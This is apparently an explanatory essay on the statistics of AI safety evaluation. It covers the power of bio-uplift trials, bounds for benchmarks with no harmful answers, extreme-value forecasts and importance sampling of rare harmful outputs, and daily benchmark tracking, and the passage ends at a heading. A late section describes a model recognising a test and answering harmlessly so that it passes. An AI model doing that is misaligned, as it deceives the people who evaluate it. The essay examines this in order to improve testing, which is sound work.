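The counts of 4 and 5 completions add 0.45 to the sum under the square root, and the group sizes subtract less than 0.03, so the precision depends almost entirely on the nine people who finished. Going 1.96 standard errors in either direction means dividing or multiplying the ratio by about 3.6, which gives a range of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

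At the lower end, AI would cut completion from 6.6 to 1.6 percent, and at the upper end it would raise completion to 17 percent. The five and four completions were far below the 24 and 47 events needed to detect a doubling, and too few to show whether AI raised or lowered completion.

The trial is more informative if the difference is measured in percentage points. The interval then runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9, which excludes the 21.6-point rise that Active Site had planned for. This supports the conclusion that AI helped less than the planners expected, but not that it didn't help. Which scale matters depends on how the result will be used. Even a 6-point rise would nearly double the number of beginners who could complete the work.

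### More information from the same people

Hong and colleagues next fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others. It also allows for some participants being more skilled than others across all tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all.

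For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the AI group completed them slightly less often. On the logarithmic scale, this interval is about half as wide as the original one. Narrowing it that much by adding participants would take roughly four times as many. Part of the narrowing comes from assuming that AI helps to a similar degree with different tasks. That assumption may not hold, since participants got usable instructions for cell culture while the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for cloning.

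Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got. The completion rate of 6.6 percent does not distinguish participants who nearly finished from those who never started. If half the internet group reaches an intermediate step, the trial has about 68 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at that step, almost twice its power for final completion. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored.

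Those steps are far from independent. Everyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task reappears at each later step. This makes it misleading to treat the steps as independent coin flips, which would put the chance of a score of 21 or more at about five in a million. A better analysis, which uses only the furthest step each person reached, gave probabilities between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped, depending on the task.

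Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. That seems a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the probabilities. The researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, and analysts who have seen their data can unintentionally favor the method that gives a more interesting answer. Someone who tries five independent analyses of pure noise at an alpha of 0.05 has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance here would be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the researchers would have tried if the data had been different.

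The trial is more credible because four versions of the Bayesian model gave similar pooled estimates and Active Site had registered one intermediate milestone per task in advance. The AI group did better on three of the four milestones for the main tasks, though the smallest p-value was 0.084. If a new trial registered the furthest step reached as its primary outcome, a result like this one would deserve full weight.

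### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A study with 36 percent power will probably miss the effect. If it does detect it, the estimate will probably be too big, because only the larger estimates are statistically significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two quantities that describe this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. For a one-sided test and a positive effect,

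exaggeration = 1 + φ(c − μ) / (μ × power)

where μ is the true effect in standard errors, c is the cutoff and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At 36 percent power the true effect is 1.29 standard errors, which is below the cutoff of 1.645. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 1.28 times too large, and the average one is 1.8 times too large. A true rise of 5.8 points in completion, the amount that corresponds to an odds ratio of 2, would on average appear as a rise of more than 10 points in the trials that detected it.

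The table uses the more common two-sided test at an alpha of 0.05. The exaggeration at 36 percent power is slightly smaller with this test because it requires a larger true effect to reach that power.

| Power | True effect in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.80 | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.4 | 0.01% |
| 36% | 1.60 | 1.65 | 0.05% |
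| 17% | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | 5% |
| 6% | 0.30 | 7.9 | 20% |

The last row matches an example from Gelman and Carlin. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time and other parents 48 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research suggests that real differences in the sex ratio are rarely more than about a percentage point. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign one time in five and be about eight times too large on average. Similarly, with 1,500 answers from each of two model versions and a base rate near 50 percent, a test for a one-point difference between them has 8 or 9 percent power, and its significant results exaggerate the difference more than fourfold.

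Active Site's trial contains a likely case of exaggeration in the cell-culture task. In the full groups, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference of 13.6 points (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference of 17.2 points (p = 0.025).

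The second result is hardly stronger evidence than the first. The excluded participants had mostly failed in both groups (2 of 13 succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without), so removing them raised both success rates and widened the gap. Excluding people who were often absent can be sensible if the aim is to measure AI's effect on people who use it, but it loses some of the protection of randomization, because having AI may affect who keeps coming. Active Site also tested four individual tasks without adjusting alpha. Dividing 0.05 by four gives a threshold of 0.0125, which a p-value of 0.025 does not meet.

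To estimate the exaggeration, Gelman and Carlin advise taking the assumed true effect from outside the data. The trial's plan provides one, since Active Site had expected AI to raise cell-culture success from 53 to 58 percent. The standard error among the regular attenders was 7.9 points. If the true gain was 5 points, the test had about 16 percent power, and the average significant estimate would be 17 points, or 3.4 times the true gain. The trial found 17.2 points, so a small gain could easily have produced this result. This doesn't show that the true gain is 5 points, because the plan's predictions were badly wrong for other tasks and could be wrong here too.

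The psychologist Daniël Lakens objects to the whole approach. In *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025), he calls the idea of sign errors incoherent and prefers to teach critical effect sizes, meaning the smallest observed effect that can be significant. Gelman replied that the calculations are meant for people who select results by significance, and that he still recommends them for that use, though he rarely selects results that way in his own research.

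Lakens's alternative is useful for planning a test of a model because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, a 2.6-fold increase, for a significant result. Gelman and Carlin's calculation is more useful for judging how much a published result exaggerates the true effect, which still requires a guess about that effect.

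### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

Data can show that an effect is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, researchers choose that limit, called the margin, before they see the results. They run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the upper margin and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower margin. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the researchers may report that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. When only an increase would be dangerous, the upper test is enough, and statisticians call it a non-inferiority test.

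If Active Site had set the margin at a doubling of the completion rate, the trial could not have ruled out an increase that large, because the upper limit of the risk ratio is about 2.3 for a one-sided test. It could have ruled out a fivefold increase. There is some basis for a fivefold margin. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Someone who finds a much smaller increase in that likelihood unacceptable would need a tighter margin.

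Ruling out smaller increases takes more observations. If AI truly made no difference and 6.6 percent of both groups finished, ruling out a doubling with 80 percent power would take about 370 people per group, and ruling out an increase by half would take about 1,070. For a deployed model with a bad-answer rate of 1.0 percent, showing that an update has not raised the rate by 0.2 points or more takes about 30,600 scored answers from each version. A rise from 1.00 to 1.03 percent is statistically significant with a million answers a month, but it is well within that 0.2-point margin.

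Some researchers try to interpret a null result by calculating the study's power to detect the effect it observed. This calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. When the p-value is exactly 0.05, the observed effect equals the cutoff for significance and the calculated power is 50 percent. Any higher p-value gives lower power, so every nonsignificant result looks underpowered, even one from a huge study of an effect that doesn't exist. Gelman and Carlin note that people often use such calculations to explain away results they dislike.

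Hong and colleagues also calculated power after the trial, but they avoided this circularity by assuming odds ratios of 2 and 3. Using the internet group's observed completion rate, they calculated that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting the smaller effect and a 73 percent chance of detecting the larger one.

### OpenAI's 100-person study

A dispute over the harm from false alarms and misses followed OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), two years before Active Site published. OpenAI gave written research tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, the average score was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

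According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. Instead, OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold to 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, that raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to 1.1.

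According to Walsh (2024), critics objected mainly to this correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that it suits searches through many unrelated possibilities, while OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI wrote that misses may be much worse than false alarms when trying to detect a dangerous model, which makes such a strict threshold hard to defend. Marcus was right to object to the correction, but total accuracy is a convincing single test only if OpenAI would have chosen it before seeing the scores.

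Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if each task were an independent coin flip. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better researchers, it could do better on every one. He also wrote that experts were four times as likely to succeed at one task with GPT-4, but that compares four people out of 25 with one out of 25 (one-sided p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). Picking the most striking of several small comparisons usually exaggerates the effect.

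### A large benefit on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month as the Active Site paper, reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study had only 57 participants, but the ten without a science background each answered many questions, some with AI and some without, so each served as their own comparison.

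The gap between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio for Active Site's primary outcome is 0.78, and on the logarithmic scale the two results differ by about 2.3 standard errors. Both results can be correct because the studies measured different abilities. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to questions and computer tasks, where a novice can succeed by copying what the model writes, and the models alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Active Site's participants had to turn advice into weeks of physical work, and a mistake at any stage could ruin it. The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models explain little of the gap.

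AI also showed no benefit on one of the eight computer-based tests, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it. Everyone received the key scientific paper for this problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it, which probably made AI less useful.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the transcripts from Active Site's participants. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Active Site's interval applies to mid-2025 models. A larger trial that summer would have narrowed the interval, but would not have shown how much a 2026 model helps.

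## Safety benchmarks with no harmful answers, and harms too rare to observe

Active Site had only nine successes to analyze, and safety tests often produce no harmful answers. The widely used benchmark AdvBench consists of 520 prompts that ask for harmful help. If a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, its measured harm rate is zero, although its true rate is probably higher. The ordinary confidence interval fails when the count is zero, so testers need an exact bound.

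### The rule of three

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p and the prompts are independent, the chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57 percent, or one harmful answer in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983, in a medical paper titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

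Using ten times as many prompts cuts the bound to a tenth, a much larger reduction than the square-root law gives for ordinary standard errors. This holds only if none of the answers are harmful. A single harmful answer among the 520 raises the bound to 0.91 percent.

The same expression gives the chance that a bad model passes by luck. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts on average has a 59 percent chance of giving none on 520 prompts, and a 73 percent chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another benchmark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this false certification. For the same model, reducing the chance of false certification below 5 percent takes 2,995 prompts.

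### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The 59 percent is the chance that such a model passes. How likely it is that a model that passed has such a rate depends on what the testers believed beforehand, and on how often a safer model would pass too. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate p_u with an acceptable one p_s. A clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

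[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Suppose one model gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 and another at 0.0005. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the first has a 59 percent chance of passing with no harmful answers and the second has a 77 percent chance, a ratio of 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model has the higher rate from 50 percent to 44 percent.

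Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. To reach a target ratio τ with a result that contains no harmful answers, testers need about −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) prompts, where p_u is the elevated rate of harmful answers and p_s is the acceptable rate. In the table, p_s is always half of p_u.

| Elevated rate | Under 5% chance of passing by luck | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
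|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If a regulator considers it 100 times worse and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100 before release makes sense.

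Solving the formula for the harm rate gives the lowest rate that a benchmark of a given size can address. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as the largest feasible number, a result with no harmful answers can halve the odds only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, Kaur advises laboratories to rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The mathematics is sound, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and some researchers have generated more than a million test queries for one study.

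### When one failure is weaker evidence than none

Kaur claims that a result with no harmful answers can outweigh a single observed failure. For 520 prompts, the next table gives the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of the elevated rate.

| Elevated against acceptable rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
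| 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If the elevated rate is 1 percent, a clean result is strong evidence against it, cutting its odds about fourteenfold. A single failure is also evidence for the safer rate, because a model with a 1 percent rate should give about five harmful answers in 520. A clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does, and in the opposite direction, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. For rarer harms, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them.

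All of this concerns how often a model causes harm. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain dangerous answer at all, though no number of tests without such an answer can prove that it can't.

### Eight benchmarks and their assumptions

Kaur also calculated how well eight existing test suites could detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. None reached 80 percent power, which takes about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 19 percent power, AdvBench had 23 percent, and the largest suite, with 2,100 questions, had 59 percent. Seven of the eight are still large enough to certify a single model, because they have at least 299 prompts, which gives a model with a 1 percent harm rate no more than a 5 percent chance of passing by luck.

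Kaur assumed the harm rates, so these calculations differ only in the number of prompts. Some of the suites don't measure harmful answers. The smallest, XSTest, uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

The calculations also assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 3.4. Dividing 520 by 3.4 and applying the rule of three gives a bound of about 2 percent. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families. That model gives a bound of about 1.2 percent, still twice the original.

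Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases. Each case is a prompt, and Anthropic sampled five answers to each one, for a total of 1,640 answers. As Kaur points out, users receive individual answers, and the rate per answer can't be calculated from the published numbers.

The measured harm rate also depends on who or what scores the answers. A judge that flags borderline answers as harmful raises the rate, which can make harms in a category frequent enough for a benchmark to detect, but the benchmark then measures a broader kind of harm.

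Better tests can also reduce the number of trials required. Suppose a team of skilled red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior and adapt to the model's answers, would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models gave harmful answers at a rate of 0.001 and acceptable ones at 0.0005. If the team would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. Laboratories therefore need to know how often a team succeeds against acceptable models, not just unsafe ones. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team writes, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

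### One in a million, 2,500 times a day

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harm rate of 1 in a million would produce about 2,500 harmful answers daily. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three million independent prompts with no harmful answers.

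Most messages are harmless, so a rate measured on harmful requests doesn't apply to all of them. If one message in 10,000 asked for the kind of help that AdvBench tests, there would be 250,000 such requests a day. A model that gave no harmful answers on AdvBench could still give about 1,400 a day in response to these requests.

Asking each question only once misses much of this risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on the 313 StrongREJECT questions. With one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

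The judge, itself a language model, may have mislabeled some of those answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of questions with only harmless answers will appear to have at least one harmful answer after 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible. A judge's errors matter more when harms are rare, because false alarms can easily outnumber the real events.

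### Forecasting the riskiest query

A harmless answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a given behavior. If asked once, a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and one with a 1 in a billion chance will both almost certainly get a harmless answer, but the first is far more worrying.

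Testers can estimate an elicitation probability by sampling many answers. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, they can also calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly. Jones and colleagues then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries and extrapolate that growth to larger numbers of queries.

Their reasoning comes from extreme-value theory, the study of the largest of many random draws. Averages of many draws tend toward a bell curve, and under fairly general conditions maxima tend toward one of three other distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score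 above ψ, the assumption is that at the top of the range

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which is a slip.

If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the negative exponent by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has dropped from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. If the line continues, the exponent should be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about one time in 60, although no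 query in the test had a probability close to that.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries seeking information about 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. About 72 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

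With 100 queries, the average error was about 2 orders of magnitude for most deployment sizes. With 1,000 queries, it fell to between 1.2 and 1.5. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell-curve method. This is an advantage because an underestimate makes a model seem safer than it is.

The method did better in an experiment closer to actual misuse, in which the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the probabilities in this experiment were much higher, so there was less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

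### When the tail is not a straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the true maximum for 2,050 others.

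They trace the error to three causes. First, the highest scores in any test are partly luck, so the fitted line is noisy even if the true tail is straight. With the usual way of plotting the scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high. Second, the tail may curve, which can push the forecast in either direction. Third, the test may be missing a rare kind of query, in which case the forecast is too low.

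Queries missing from the test are the hardest problem to deal with. If one query in 100,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of containing none. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary queries, and no curve fitted to them can show how the model responds to the dangerous kind. By the rule of three, a test needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous query.

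Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance by giving the same model the same instruction, so their test queries were likely to resemble the later ones. Real users write much more varied queries, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training still requires examples of the rare queries. They acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in thousands of longer replies and found no leaks from the trained model.

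### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasting extrapolates from queries that testers have tried to ones they haven't. Importance sampling instead reduces the number of samples needed to measure the elicitation probability of a single query. Testers build a version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from it, and correct the estimate for the difference between the two versions. Angell and colleagues build this version by steering, which means altering the model's internal activations while it generates text.

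Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the steered model does. Let h(x) be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The testers draw k answers from the steered model and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is called the importance weight. An answer that steering made 5,000 times as likely counts for only 1/5,000.

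Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the steered model does so half the time, with every harmful answer exactly 5,000 times as likely as before. Among 500 steered answers, about 250 will be harmful. Weighting each of these by 1/5,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. The standard error is about 4.5 percent of the estimate. Getting the same precision by sampling from the original model would take five million answers, and 500 of its answers would have a 95 percent chance of containing nothing harmful.

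In practice, steering makes some harmful answers much more likely than others, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. At best, it needed 500 answers instead of 10,000 for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weakest at that low end. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples used as the reference contain one harmful answer on average, and often none. Angell and colleagues left out queries whose samples contained no harmful answers, so the remaining references at that rate are 58 percent too high on average. Agreement with such a rough reference can show little more than that an estimate has about the right order of magnitude.

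Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT.

### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer to a query, each with a probability of 0.00005. The steered model gives one kind half the time and the other once in 10,000 tries. The weights are 0.0001 for the common kind and 0.5 for the rare kind.

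In 95 percent of samples of 500 answers, the rare kind never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true rate, and it looks very precise because all the observed weights are equal. In most of the remaining samples, the rare kind appears once and adds 0.5/500 = 0.001, which makes the estimate more than ten times too high. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over all possible samples.

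Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that account for this. If μ is the true probability and r the share of the altered model's answers that are harmful, then with N answers

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first part is large when the altered model still gives few harmful answers. In the second part, χ² measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of different harmful answers. It is zero in the example where every harmful answer became 5,000 times as likely, and about 1,250 in the example with two kinds of harmful answer. In the second example, the true standard error is 2.2 times the rate, but the standard error estimated from a typical sample is 4.5 percent.

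Testers can't reliably estimate χ² from their samples, because the answers that contribute most to it rarely appear. Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its words. If steering changed each word's probability by only 2 percent in the same direction, the weight of a 500-word answer would change by a factor of about 20,000.

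Yang and colleagues train the altered model by adjusting its weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need to start with examples of the harmful behavior, which may be hard to get if the behavior is rare. They tested the method on events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, they used 128 answers per estimate, and 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They chose events whose probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of certain words, and a harmful plan spread over many steps may be harder to find.

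Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of an altered one. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the testers pause it at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drop some of the others. The copies split their parent's weight, so a partial answer with weight 1/100 might become ten copies with weight 1/1,000 each. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be harmful. It is unbiased however badly the testers choose what to copy, but choosing badly makes it noisy. It will still usually be zero if no partial answer leads to harm.

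### Scoring the estimates

An estimate of zero is a problem for anyone comparing these methods. On a logarithmic scale it is infinitely far from any true probability, so one failed search can ruin a method's average score. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that remains finite:

loss = ∫ (t − truth) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from the truth to the estimate

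The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate has nearly five times the loss of the high one.

Parulekar and Liu used this loss to compare methods on very small models, for which other researchers had run about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lowest loss on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method won because it tends to overestimate. For a harm that could kill people, a consistent overestimate is often better than an underestimate, but it might not be for a company that investigates every alarm.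 Testers should choose the weighting, α, before they see which method it favors.

### Prompts unlike those of real users

These bounds and estimates apply only to prompts like those in the test, so their value depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, while the benchmarks imitate people with bad intentions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

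Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the StrongREJECT questions 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about demeaning people, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The second figure is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so it may well be too high. But when the researchers sampled directly from the original model with the riskiest rephrasings, harmful answers appeared at about the predicted rates.

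A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to the next user. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They estimated the risk for 30 percent of the rephrased questions and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers seem to have divided the rephrasings at random, which would put versions of the same question in both groups. Predicting the risk for entirely new questions would be a harder test.

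Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. That makes the test more realistic, but people who want to misuse a model will change their requests once they learn what works.

### A model that recognizes the test

A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, and adding prompts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an unsafe model would recognize a benchmark and answer every prompt harmlessly. It would then pass at least 20 percent of the time, however long the benchmark is. A model that is never harmful would always pass, so a clean result could reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of five at most. If an unsafe model never recognized the benchmark and the prompts were independent, adding prompts would increase that factor without limit.

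Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If a model chooses one strategy for the whole test, its answers together can reveal no more than that choice does. Red-teamers face the same difficulty when they measure their success rate on a model known to be unsafe, since that model may not hide its behavior as well as the one they want to test.

Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts also measure how the original model responds to test prompts. If something in those prompts reveals that they are a test, either method can accurately estimate a probability that is misleadingly low. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment, when the prompts are real. Testers would then check the results repeatedly as they arrive, so they would need a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.

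## A daily test of Claude Code and the cost of checking every day

Marginlab, which is independent of the large AI developers, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day and publishes the share it solves, along with weekly and monthly totals. The tasks come from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* traces the project to Anthropic's postmortem of the 2025 faults. Marginlab always tests the newest release of Claude Code and adds no software of its own, so a lower score could come from the model, from Claude Code or from Anthropic's servers. This makes a fault harder to diagnose, but it means the test covers the same combination that users get.

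### What 50 runs can detect

According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the tracker's results counts as significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about 13.8 points over one day (50 runs), 4.8 points over a week (350 runs) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 runs).

The daily threshold is 1.96 standard errors. At a pass rate of 55 percent, the standard error for 50 runs is √(0.55 × 0.45/50), or 7.0 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is nearly 20 points, a fall from 55 to about 35 percent.

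The other two thresholds look slightly too low. At the same pass rate, the formula gives 5.2 points for a week and 2.6 for four weeks. With the published thresholds, the false alarm rates would be about 7 and 8 percent instead of 5.

Marginlab has conceded that its daily intervals are too wide to be very useful and that the weekly totals are more sensitive. It would like larger samples, but 50 runs already cost $100 to $150 a day at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

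### The alert of January 2026

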